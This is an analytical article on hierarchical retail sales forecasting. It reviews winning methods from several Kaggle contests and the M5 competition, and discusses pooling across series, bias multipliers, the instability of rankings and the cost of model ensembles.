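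Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six contests by reading what the top 25 entrants had posted about their methods. They also made two naive forecasts for each contest, one repeating the latest value and the other the value from the same point in the last season. The table gives the errors of the winner and the 50th-placed entry as a share of the better naive forecast's error:

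| Contest | What entrants forecast | Series | Winning method | Winner | 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | Weekly revenue by store and department | 3,331 | Shared patterns, then local models | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart stormy weather, 2015 | Daily units by product and store | 255 | Smooth curves, then global linear regression | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily revenue by store | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 0.26 | 0.29 |
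| Wikipedia traffic, 2017 | Daily views by page and type of traffic | about 145,000 | Neural networks | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Corporación Favorita, 2018 | Daily units by product and store | about 210,000 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit restaurants, 2018 | Daily visits by restaurant | 821 | Boosted trees and neural networks | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Most of the contests used different error measures, so a ratio of 0.40 in one isn't necessarily comparable to 0.40 in another. The 2014 Walmart contest used absolute errors in dollars and gave holiday weeks five times the weight of other weeks. Rossmann used squared percentage errors, and Favorita used squared errors in the logarithm of one plus sales.

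Every contest scored a single level of the hierarchy, so entrants had no reason to make forecasts add up, and the results provide evidence about pooling but not about reconciliation. Some of the measures discouraged forecasts that add up. For a product with Poisson sales averaging half a unit a day, the best forecast under Favorita's measure is 0.37 units. Across ten such stores, these forecasts sum to 3.7, but the best forecast of total sales under the same measure is 4.6, and total sales average 5.

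### Shared patterns at Walmart

The 2014 contest covered 45 Walmart stores and 81 departments. Entrants had 143 weeks of sales and had to forecast the next 39. That history was too short to estimate a reliable seasonal pattern from one store alone.

Bojer (2019), in *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions*, describes how the winner estimated seasonal patterns from all the stores at once:

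1. Shift the data so that each holiday falls in the same week every year.
2. Put one department's sales in a table with a row for each week and a column for each store.
3. Split the table into layers with a singular value decomposition, and keep only the 10 to 15 largest of the 45.
4. Add the remaining layers together to get a smoother version of the table.
5. Forecast each store's smoothed series with a local model. The best version separated out the seasonal pattern, applied exponential smoothing to the rest, and then put the pattern back.

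The decomposition in step 3 writes the sales table $\mathbf{X}$ as

$$
\mathbf{X} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,\mathbf{u}_k\mathbf{v}_k' .
$$

Each layer combines a pattern over the weeks, $\mathbf{u}_k$, with a list of how strongly each store follows it, $\mathbf{v}_k$. The number $\sigma_k$ is the size of the layer, and, as Boston University's *Recap* explains, the largest come first. Suppose a department has these sales, in thousands of dollars, at stores A, B and C (columns) in two ordinary weeks and Christmas week (rows):

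$$
\begin{bmatrix} 12 & 8 & 20 \\ 8 & 12 & 20 \\ 20 & 20 & 40 \end{bmatrix}
=
\begin{bmatrix} 10 & 10 & 20 \\ 10 & 10 & 20 \\ 20 & 20 & 40 \end{bmatrix}
+
\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0 \\ -2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} .
$$

The two tables on the right are the layers, with sizes of 60 and 4. In the large layer, every store sells twice as much at Christmas as in an ordinary week. Dropping the small layer removes the ups and downs of stores A and B. This improves the forecast if they were due to chance, but makes it worse if store A's good week came from a street festival that returns every year.

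Using fewer layers pools the stores more strongly. With one layer, all stores in a department share the same pattern and differ only in scale, much as with a group seasonal index. With all 45, the table is unchanged and nothing is pooled. Twelve layers reduce the table from 6,435 numbers to 2,256 and still let each store combine several patterns. The method minimizes squared error, so the largest stores have the most influence on the patterns unless the analyst rescales the data first.

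The final entry averaged several models, but Bojer reports that the best of them would have won by itself. No other leading entrant pooled seasonal patterns in this way, but the advantage was small. The third-placed entrant blended the two closest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth and warm days, and scored only 4% worse than the winner. The naive forecast was 37% worse than the winner, so simple methods with well-aligned holidays closed about nine tenths of that gap. *Kaggle Walmart Recruiting Challenge Third Place*, the entrant's code archive, also contains a simpler version without judgment calls, which scored 1.6% worse than the third-placed entry.

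Machine-learning models did badly unless entrants combined them with statistical ones. Bojer suspects this was because the available inputs, such as fuel prices and unemployment, were of little use for forecasting, and because entrants hadn't put stores of different sizes on a common scale, which would have let the models learn from all the stores together.

### A contest without departments

Entrants in the stormy weather contest had to predict sales in the three days before and after extreme weather. Walmart had removed those days from the sales history, but entrants could see sales on both sides of each gap, so the task was closer to filling in missing data than to forecasting.

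The data identified products, stores and weather stations, but didn't group products into departments or categories. The winner fitted a smooth curve over time to each series, then used one linear regression to model the remaining variation in all the series. Its inputs included weekdays, holidays, Black Friday and the weather, although the weather helped very little. The regression could pool the effect of a Saturday or a holiday across all 255 series without information on which products were alike. A local model also did well, finishing fifth.

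### Store averages at Rossmann

The Rossmann winner trained XGBoost on all 1,115 drugstores together. Bojer and Meldgaard credit much of this success to averages taken at different levels of the hierarchy, such as average sales by product, but the contest data had only store totals. *Winning Model Documentation* (Jacobusse, 2015), the winner's own account, describes averages for individual stores over the past quarter, half-year, year and two years, taken separately for different weekdays, promotions and holidays.

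Jacobusse also tried daily and monthly averages over all stores, but they didn't improve the model, perhaps because promotions had much larger effects. Jacobusse instead pooled information by training one model on every store, with store type and product range among its inputs. Trees can't extend a trend, so Jacobusse fitted a linear trend to each store and used it as another input. Guo and Berkhahn's neural network with learned store vectors came third.

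Most of the winner's lead over the naive forecast probably came from promotions. These followed a two-week cycle, so the naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales, often carried promotion sales into a week without one, or the reverse. Another benchmark used each store's median sales for the same weekday, year and promotion status. Its error was 31% higher than the winner's, compared with 291% higher for the naive forecast. The medians removed about two thirds of the naive forecast's error without using data from other stores.

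Jacobusse also multiplied every forecast by 0.995, and later concluded that 0.985 would have been better. A multiplier below one improves the contest score because the model learned the average logarithm of sales, while the contest measured squared percentage errors, which, like absolute ones, favour low forecasts. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the best multiplier is $e^{-1.5s^2}$, which is 0.985 when $s = 0.1$. The adjusted forecasts are then about 2% below expected sales, and so is their sum, which would make a chain-wide budget too low.

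### Group statistics at Favorita

Corporación Favorita asked for forecasts of the daily sales of 3,901 products in 54 stores over 16 days. The data grouped products into classes and families, and stores into cities, states, types and clusters. The winning team calculated recent averages, measures of spread and other statistics by store, product, class and combinations of these. It used the statistics as inputs to LightGBM and a neural network, with a separate model for each day ahead, and averaged the forecasts with those of two further models. The team trained on at most five months of recent sales, because older data made the validation forecasts worse.

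Other leading entries were similar. *5th Place Solution of Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting*, by LenzDu, describes 16 LightGBM models, one for each day ahead. Their inputs included average sales, promotion counts and counts of days without sales, some of them calculated by item or store group. The entry averaged these models' forecasts with those of two kinds of neural network, and each of the three model types would have finished in the top 1% alone. According to the forum thread *Corporación Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting*, a single network from the winning team would have come third. The thread also quotes a member of the eighth-placed team, who left out the item identifier because it led to overfitting. This fits the later finding by Iyer and Dabbeeru that product identifiers can make forecasts much worse for products outside the training data.

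The agreement between entrants is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because similar designs spread partly by copying. LenzDu's LightGBM model, for example, improved on code that other entrants had shared publicly during the contest. The 50th-placed entry was almost as accurate as the winner, and Bojer and Meldgaard caution that differences among the top 25 could be due to chance.

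### Did the hierarchy make global models better?

All six winners shared information between series in some way. From this and the comparison with naive forecasts, Bojer and Meldgaard infer that global models gain more when they have access to the hierarchy than they did in the M4 competition, whose data had no hierarchy. Their 2020 paper gives the 2014 Walmart contest as an example. The journal version, *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021), repeats the inference without this example.

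The comparison they rely on can't isolate the value of global models, because naive forecasts are a very weak form of local model. They chose them because exponential smoothing needs series without gaps, which most of the contests didn't provide. The M4 organisers, by contrast, included many established methods as benchmarks. Four of the reviewed contests had stronger rivals built mainly from traditional methods, and these were much closer to the winner:

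| Contest | Stronger benchmark or entry | Its error above the winner's | Naive error above the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales | Last year's weeks, adjusted for growth | 4% | 37% |
| Rossmann | Each store's medians | 31% | 291% |
| Wikipedia traffic | Kalman filters and moving medians | 6% | 37% |
| Recruit restaurants | Kalman filter | 2.4% | 36% |

A Kalman filter is a classical method that updates its estimate of a series with each new observation. Every winner also averaged several models, which contributed to their remaining leads, so pooling does not account for all of the difference.

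The winner's lead doesn't consistently grow with the amount of hierarchy information either. The stormy weather contest provided almost none, yet its winner's relative error was 0.70, slightly better than the 0.73 in the 2014 Walmart contest, which provided stores, departments and store types. This is weak evidence against the inference, though, because the stormy weather task was made easier by having sales from both before and after each gap.

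The contests also differ from the M4 in ways that would favour global models even without a hierarchy. The M4 organisers excluded intermittent series, but in four of the six contests over 98% of the series were at least somewhat intermittent. The noisier a series is, the more its forecast can gain from other series. Some contests also provided data on promotions, holidays or restaurant reservations in advance, and a global model can learn their effects from all the series together.

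The methods also changed over the period. XGBoost came out after the 2014 Walmart contest, and entrants had barely begun to adapt it to sales data by the time of the stormy weather contest. Bojer and Meldgaard acknowledge that it's impossible to know whether statistical methods would still win those two contests today.

Many entrants never described their methods. The review has methods for only 60 of the 150 entries that finished in the top 25 of the six contests, including only six of the 25 in each of the stormy weather and Rossmann contests. Some of the missing entries may have used local models. Bojer and Meldgaard think this is very unlikely to matter in the four later contests, because their series were intermittent and depended heavily on outside information. That is a reasonable guess for Favorita, where every published method in the top 25 used boosted trees or neural networks,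 but less reasonable for Recruit, where a Kalman filter came 33rd.

The review reports no test that removes the hierarchy from a winning method and measures the loss of accuracy. For the 2014 Walmart contest, such a test would run the same local models on the original sales and on the smoothed table. For Favorita, it would retrain the models without the store and class averages. The closest result is Jacobusse's failed attempt to add averages over all Rossmann stores, but it concerns one kind of input in a contest with few hierarchy levels.

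The contest organisers also didn't release the hidden sales afterwards, so Bojer and Meldgaard couldn't check whether the winners' gains came from sparse products or from a few large ones. In *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, Bojer (2022) proposed a framework for testing forecasting methods by removing their parts one at a time, and wrote that research into why these methods work was still at a very early stage.

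## The M5 competition on Walmart sales

The M5 filled several gaps left by earlier Kaggle contests. Its organisers ran established forecasting methods on the same data as the entrants, scored every level of the hierarchy, and released the hidden sales afterwards so anyone could check the results. The contest ran from March to June 2020 and drew 5,507 teams from 101 countries.

Teams submitted forecasts for the bottom level only, and all twelve levels counted equally towards the score. For three months, a public leaderboard scored their forecasts against 28 days of hidden sales. The organisers then released those sales, and teams had a month to forecast the next 28 days, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, without feedback.

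According to Makridakis and colleagues, fewer than half of the teams beat a forecast that repeats the last known day's sales. 415 teams (7.5%) beat bottom-up exponential smoothing, the most accurate of the 24 benchmarks. Another 257 teams made forecasts that would have beaten it but chose a different set as their final entry. The five prize winners were the only teams to improve on that benchmark by more than 20%.

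### Five winning methods

| Entrant | Models | What each model learned from | Last step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YeonJun In | 220 LightGBM | One store, or one category or department in a store | Average six forecasts per series | 0.520 |
| Matthias Anderer | 50 LightGBM, plus N-BEATS networks | One store | Match a separate forecast of the total, average five forecasts | 0.528 |
| Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 43 recurrent networks | Product-store series | Average all 43 | 0.536 |
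| Masanori Miyahara | 40 LightGBM | One store, for one week of the forecast | None | 0.536 |
| Alan Lahoud | 7 LightGBM | One department | Scale to recent sales | 0.536 |

In, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea with little forecasting experience, trained models on 110 overlapping sets of series, one for each of 10 stores, 30 store-category pairs and 70 store-department pairs. Each set had two models, one that forecast a day at a time and used its own forecasts as inputs for later days, and one that didn't use its own forecasts. A detergent in the Household 1 department therefore got six forecasts, which In averaged with equal weights. Two came from models of all 3,049 products in its store, two from models of the store's 1,047 household products, and two from models of the 532 products in its department.

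Each model in this entry trained on data from a single store, so it pooled sales across products but not across stores. All the models used the Tweedie loss, and In compared them by the average and variability of their errors over the last four 28-day periods before the test. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so In kept both recursive and non-recursive models.

Jeon and Seong's recurrent networks also used a form of the Tweedie loss. They trained the networks on sampled predictions instead of actual past sales, much as a recursive model has to use its own predictions after the first day. The 43 networks were versions of 12 networks, each saved at several points late in training. Miyahara trained four models per store, one for each week ahead, so that no model had to use its own forecasts as inputs.

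Lahoud trained on whole departments across all ten stores, then multiplied the forecasts for each department in each store by a factor that made their average equal to average sales over the previous 28 days. If the forecasts averaged 1,050 units a day and recent sales had averaged 1,000, every forecast in that group fell by 4.8%. This is a kind of middle-out forecasting, because the 28-day average served as the forecast for each of the 70 store-department series and the trees determined only how to divide it between products and days.

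Most of the other methods that entrants described also trained LightGBM on stores or departments. Among the exceptions, the team in 16th place chose between LightGBM and a Kalman filter for each series, and the team in 17th averaged LightGBM with a linear regression fitted to many series together.

### The trend multiplier

Anderer's LightGBM models took prices, the calendar and product identifiers as inputs, but not past sales. They could estimate how a Saturday or a price cut affects a product's sales, but had little information about whether sales across the whole chain were growing. For that, Anderer used N-BEATS, a neural network that forecasts a series from its own history. Anderer trained it on the 24 series at the five highest levels, but used only its forecast of the company total to correct the LightGBM models. The other forecasts served as a check.

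Anderer and Li (2021), in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, explain how the forecast of the total affected the products. Let $e$ be actual sales minus the forecast. The gradient that LightGBM used in training was

$$
g = \begin{cases} -2e & \text{if } e < 0, \\ -2\lambda e & \text{if } e \ge 0 . \end{cases}
$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary squared error. With $\lambda$ below 1, the loss penalizes an underestimate less than an equally large overestimate, which lowers the forecasts. Suppose a leaf contains two rows with sales of 0 and 2, and the current forecast for both is 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the gradients are 2 and −1.9, and the second derivatives are 2 and 1.9. The full correction is $-0.1/3.9$, which lowers the forecast to 0.974.

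Anderer tried values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 to find the one that brought the sum of the product-store forecasts closest to the N-BEATS forecast over the 28 days. The best value was 0.95. To make the result more stable, Anderer trained each store's model with 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and averaged the five forecasts.

Makridakis and colleagues describe these multipliers as adjustments to finished forecasts, but a multiplier of 0.95 used that way would cut every forecast by 5%. Inside the loss, the size of the cut depends on how noisy the sales are. If sales follow a Poisson distribution, the same multiplier lowers the forecast by 1.9% for a product that sells one unit a day, but by only 0.2% for a product that sells 100.

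The best multiplier can change a lot from one month to the next. Anderer and Li later calculated that 1.16 would have been best for the 28 days before the test period. For the product that sells one unit a day, a multiplier of 1.16 would have given a forecast about 8% higher than 0.95 did. Reusing 1.16 for the test period would have caused a serious error, which the N-BEATS forecast prevented.

### Where the gains were

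The table shows the weighted RMSSE of the five winners, two other entries from the top 50, and the benchmark:

| Entry | Company total | Stores | Store-departments | Products, all stores | Product-stores | All twelve levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up exponential smoothing | 0.426 | 0.580 | 0.728 | 1.012 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| In (1st) | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.573 | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
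| Anderer (2nd) | 0.186 | 0.416 | 0.594 | 1.023 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| Jeon and Seong (3rd) | 0.236 | 0.421 | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| Miyahara (4th) | 0.254 | 0.418 | 0.579 | 0.963 | 0.886 | 0.536 |
| Lahoud (5th) | 0.213 | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.995 | 0.897 | 0.536 |
| "Daniela A" (28th) | 0.162 | 0.483 | 0.679 | 0.988 | 0.892 | 0.561 |
| "golubyatniks" (48th) | 0.359 | 0.455 | 0.600 | 0.956 | 0.879 | 0.576 |

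In's overall score was 22.4% better than the benchmark. The error was 53% lower for the company total, but only 3.4% lower for products in individual stores. About 94% of the overall improvement came from the nine levels without individual products.

The rest of the top 50 show the same pattern. On average they beat the benchmark by about 40% on the company total, about 23% on departments, and 3% on the three levels with individual products. A retailer that needs forecasts only to restock shelves would have gained very little by replacing exponential smoothing with a typical top-50 entry.

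Anderer's method gave up accuracy on products to get the total right. Among the top 50 entries, it ranked 48th for product totals, 49th for products by state and 48th for products by store. For product totals it was less accurate than exponential smoothing. By contrast, the team golubyatniks had the sixth-best forecasts for products in individual stores but the worst forecast of the company total in the top 50, and finished 48th overall.

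The organisers also ranked the methods with every series counting equally, which gives individual products nearly all the influence. Under this ranking, In fell to 13th place and Anderer to 47th. The top three entries had finished 8th, 10th and 11th in the main ranking. In the previous M competition, the five most accurate methods were also the top five by average rank.

Product-store forecasts became less accurate over the 28 days, while accuracy for larger groups stayed about the same. Errors tended to be larger at weekends, especially for products, so even the leading methods hadn't fully captured the weekly pattern.

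### Testing the advance predictions

Bojer and Meldgaard ended their review of earlier Kaggle contests with nine predictions for the M5:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The series would resemble those of Corporación Favorita | Partly: similar overall, but far more of the M5 series were intermittent |
| A global or hybrid method would win | Yes |
| The hierarchy would widen the gap between global and local methods | The gap was wider, but the reason is unclear |
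| Boosted trees and neural networks would beat established methods | Yes |
| Entrants would forecast quantiles by changing the loss or the training | Not always: one prizewinner scaled its point forecasts instead |
| Averages of several models would take the top places | Yes for the top three; Miyahara and Lahoud didn't average |
| Leading entrants would hold out data to test their models | Yes |
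| Prices, promotions and holidays would improve accuracy | Yes |
| Entrants would develop new ways to use the hierarchy | Mostly no |

The M5 winner's lead over the best benchmark was more than twice as large as the winners' leads in the M3 and M4, which were under 10%. Bojer and Meldgaard had expected a wider gap because global models could use the hierarchy. But In's winning models also used price and holiday data, which the benchmark lacked, and adding only calendar data to the organisers' top-down benchmark reduced its error for the company total by a quarter.

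The organisers' own tests of pooling were discouraging. They trained local models, a small neural network and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), separately for each series on its last 14 days. They also trained global versions on samples from all 30,490 series, with two extra inputs that describe how intermittent each series is. The global network had a slightly lower error than the local networks, 0.961 compared with 0.977, but the global random forest had a higher error than the local forests, 1.065 compared with 1.010. All four errors were much higher than that of exponential smoothing, 0.671.

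These benchmarks were weak because each global model learned from only three short windows per series, about 91,000 in total, although the data contain over 47 million product-store-days. The models also had no calendar, price or identifier inputs. The test shows that training on all series does little by itself, but not how much pooling helped models with In's inputs, because nobody in the contest trained those models both with and without pooling. Later tests compared models pooled by store, by state and across the whole chain, and none was best at every level.

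On the last prediction, the known methods mostly used the hierarchy in familiar ways. Entrants gave their models department and store identifiers and chose which parts of the hierarchy to train on. Anderer's alignment and Lahoud's scaling went further by using the fact that product sales add up to the totals at higher levels. Neither is reconciliation in the usual sense, because both used the higher-level forecasts only to correct the overall level of the product forecasts. Nasios and Vogklis (2023) write in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* that none of their solutions exploited the hierarchy, although they finished 21st for accuracy and third in the parallel contest for quantiles.

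Many teams tried and failed to reconcile forecasts from several levels. Makridakis and colleagues think this was probably caused by the size of the data, the crossed product and store hierarchies, the amount of computation required and the need to avoid negative forecasts. The contest is therefore poor evidence of how accurate reconciliation could have been.

The organisers also estimated how much combining entries that did well at different levels might improve accuracy. Taking the best of the top 50 at each level would have scored 0.508, against In's 0.520, but those forecasts wouldn't add up across levels. Averaging the five entries that led at the various levels gives coherent forecasts and a score of 0.510, about 2% better than In's. The organisers chose those entries after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance would probably have gained less.

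### How much the ranking depends on one month

The final ranking came from a single 28-day period, and most of the score depends on total demand in ten stores. A bias in forecasts of overall sales affects all the higher levels of the hierarchy together. Suppose a chain sells 40,000 units a day, and a good forecast of the total has a typical error of 1,500 units. A shared bias of 3%, or 1,200 units, raises the root mean squared error to $\sqrt{1{,}500^2 + 1{,}200^2} \approx 1{,}921$, an increase of 28%. For a product that sells one unit a day with Poisson noise, the same 3% bias raises the error by only 0.05%.

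Nasios and Vogklis found after the contest that multiplying their finished forecasts by 0.97 would have moved them from 21st place to first. Their tests on three earlier periods hadn't led them to make this correction. They suggest that more test periods might have made such multipliers unnecessary.

Other entrants looked for similar constants, which they called magic numbers. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (2021) examines how such numbers affect the ranking at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. Nobody could know in advance which number would work, so a team that guessed one and did well was probably lucky. Anderer's multiplier has a better basis because it came from a forecast of the total that used no future data. But one month can't show whether N-BEATS would usually get the direction right.

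Scores also vary a lot from month to month. Nasios and Vogklis's blended model scored 0.519 on one 28-day validation period and 0.598 on another, a year before the test. That difference of 0.079 is larger than the 0.056 gap between 1st and 50th place. The order within the top 50 could easily have been different in another month. The ranking wasn't necessarily random, though, since a hard month is probably hard for every method, and the five winners were well ahead of the benchmark. The finding that leading methods gained much more on totals than on products seems safer, because it holds across many entries.

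The organisers changed this part of the design for their next contest. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) collected forecasts from entrants at twelve points over almost a year, as new data arrived. It covered financial assets, though, so it doesn't show how the M5 methods would perform over a year of retail sales.

### What the organisers could not know

Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods, even after the organisers emailed them repeatedly. Makridakis and colleagues nevertheless write that all 50 used machine learning and that essentially all used global models. The known methods are not enough to establish either claim, though both are plausible because the public discussion on Kaggle was mostly about LightGBM. The evidence about the top five is much firmer, because prizewinners had to hand over their code and the organisers reproduced their forecasts.

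The M5 data may not be typical either. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* found small overall differences between Walmart and two other retailers, but about 73% of the M5 series are intermittent, compared with 25% at Favorita and 30% at a Greek supermarket chain. The Greek figures are for warehouses, which pool the sales of many stores and so have fewer days without sales.

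Walmart also keeps its prices steady, while the other two retailers rely on promotions and discounts. The comparison covered only patterns in sales, not how much prices or promotions help to predict them. A model that learns the effect of promotions from many stores could have a larger advantage at Favorita than the M5 results suggest. Several M5 organisers took part in this comparison, although its figures on intermittent series don't favour their own data.

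The organisers had no data on what forecast errors cost Walmart. They cite research in which small improvements in accuracy led to substantial savings in stock, but couldn't calculate such savings for the winning entries. The contest therefore doesn't show whether the 3% gain on products was worth more to Walmart than the 40% gain on the total.

### The Uncertainty track

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the parallel contest on the same series. Teams forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, and the levels again had equal weights. The University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page lists David Lander and Russ Wolfinger in first place, Nikolay Mamonov in second and Ioannis Nasios in third.

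Nasios and Vogklis started with the point forecasts from their accuracy entry. These were a weighted average of one LightGBM model for all stores, a separate LightGBM model for each store, and two kinds of neural network. They treated each point forecast as the median and multiplied it by a fixed factor for every other quantile. All series at the same level had the same factors, some of which were:

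| Level | 0.5% | 25% | 75% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 0.890 | 0.973 | 1.027 | 1.078 | 1.143 |
| Store-departments | 0.707 | 0.934 | 1.066 | 1.208 | 1.335 |
| Products, all stores | 0.249 | 0.795 | 1.218 | 1.720 | 2.041 |
| Product-stores | 0.005 | 0.446 | 1.884 | 3.548 | 4.066 |

The range grows from about ±10% for the total to a factor of four for one product in one store, as small, noisy counts would suggest. Using one set of factors for a whole level fully pools relative uncertainty. This works badly at the bottom level, where products sell in very different amounts. A 97.5% quantile of about 3.5 is plausible for a tin of soup with a forecast of one unit, but the same factor gives bread with a forecast of 100 units a quantile of 355, far more than the store is likely to sell.

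They corrected this with each product's own history. At the product-store level, they gave the factors a weight of 20% in the final quantiles, quantiles of the product's own daily sales over the last year and the last 28 days 70%, and quantiles of its weekly sales 10%. For products by state, they gave the product's own history a weight of 9%, and they did not correct the higher levels. Averaging the models moved the team up almost 90 places, and the corrections moved it into a prize-winning position.

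The level weights mattered here too. Lokad, a supply chain software company, reports that its team had the best forecasts for products in individual stores, which are the ones used for stocking shelves. That level contains almost three quarters of the series but counts for only about 8% of the score. As in the accuracy contest, the team with the best forecasts at this level didn't win overall.

### Do large ensembles pay?

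In's entry needed 220 models, and a retailer that updates its forecasts regularly would have to keep training all of them. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, measured what averaging adds, using ten global models and eight averages of them on the M5 data and a newer retail dataset called VN1. The M5 part of the study covered product-store series with at least two years of sales. It tested 28-day forecasts from successive days over a full year, which avoids the contest's reliance on one month. The error measures are scaled, and lower is better:

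| Method | M5: RMSSE | M5: quantile loss | M5: computing time | VN1: RMSSE | VN1: quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 hours | 1.898 | 1.503 |
| LightGBM | 0.755 | 0.247 | 12.3 hours | 3.540 | 2.318 |
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.269 | 3.2 hours | 6.535 | 4.005 |
| Simple neural network | 0.804 | 0.264 | 4.9 hours | 1.554 | 0.806 |
| Average of the two most accurate models | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 hours | 1.478 | 0.826 |
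| Average of the four most accurate models | 0.743 | 0.241 | 25.7 hours | 1.530 | 0.926 |
| Average of the five fastest models | 0.750 | 0.243 | 21.1 hours | 3.664 | 2.832 |

The table doesn't support Zanotti's conclusion that averaging models consistently improves accuracy. On the M5 data, XGBoost alone was slightly more accurate than every average. Averaging four models reduced the quantile loss by 2% but took six times as long. On VN1, averaging two models made the point forecasts 5% better, but the simple neural network had a lower quantile loss than any average.

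The comparison favours the averages of accurate models, because Zanotti chose those models by their accuracy on the test data. It also favours the best single model, since a retailer wouldn't know in advance that XGBoost would be the most accurate. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, had an RMSSE of 0.926 on the M5 data, so averaging a few models protects against a bad choice. Two or three seem to be enough, and Zanotti also recommends small averages.

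Zanotti's study doesn't test In's design directly, because Zanotti averaged different programs trained on the same series, while In averaged versions of one program trained on different parts of the hierarchy. Zanotti also scored only the most detailed level, where In's lead was smallest. Averaging might improve forecasts of the totals more if it reduces biases that many products share.

Retraining less often saved much more money than choosing a different average. When Zanotti trained the models once on the M5 data and used them for the whole year, point forecasts from the accurate averages hardly changed, and those from the fast averages got less than 2% worse. Quantile forecasts got worse by more, up to about 4% for the accurate averages. For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour of computing, Zanotti estimated that the averages would cost about $2.25 million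 with weekly retraining and $500,000 without any. These savings depend on stable sales patterns. A sudden change in shopping habits, such as during a lockdown, could make an old model much worse.

### Newer models and later contests

More recent neural networks haven't overturned the M5 results for detailed sales. In Zanotti's test, NHITS and a version of N-BEATS that accepts extra inputs had errors 8% to 10% higher than XGBoost's. Pretrained models might do better, but their general scores don't show whether they do on detailed sales.

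Newer software also makes it easy to get a bad result. In the 2026 test by Sprangers and colleagues, the neural network NHITS, run with largely default settings, scored 1.888 on the M5 data, far behind exponential smoothing. Those settings trained it to minimize absolute error, which probably made its totals far too low.

The VN1 competition, which three software and consulting companies launched in October 2024, is a useful check on findings from Walmart. Its data contain weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 online retailers and 328 warehouses between 2020 and 2024, whereas the M5 covered one company's physical stores. In Zanotti's comparison, the ranking of the methods changed completely between the two datasets. XGBoost was the best single model on the M5 data, but its error on VN1 was 22% higher than the simple neural network's. LightGBM, which dominated the M5, had more than twice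 the network's error on VN1.

Tuning may explain some of this. Zanotti took the M5 settings from leading contest entries, but had no well-tested VN1 settings for many of the models. VN1 also has fewer series, weekly instead of daily data, and less information about events. The result shows that a method's M5 ranking isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy elsewhere, but given these differences, it doesn't show that trees are worse for online retailers.

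M5 did not link forecasts to costs. VN2, a later contest in the same series, did so by asking entrants to place orders as well as make forecasts. Its winner used a single global model, which was much simpler than In's 220 models.
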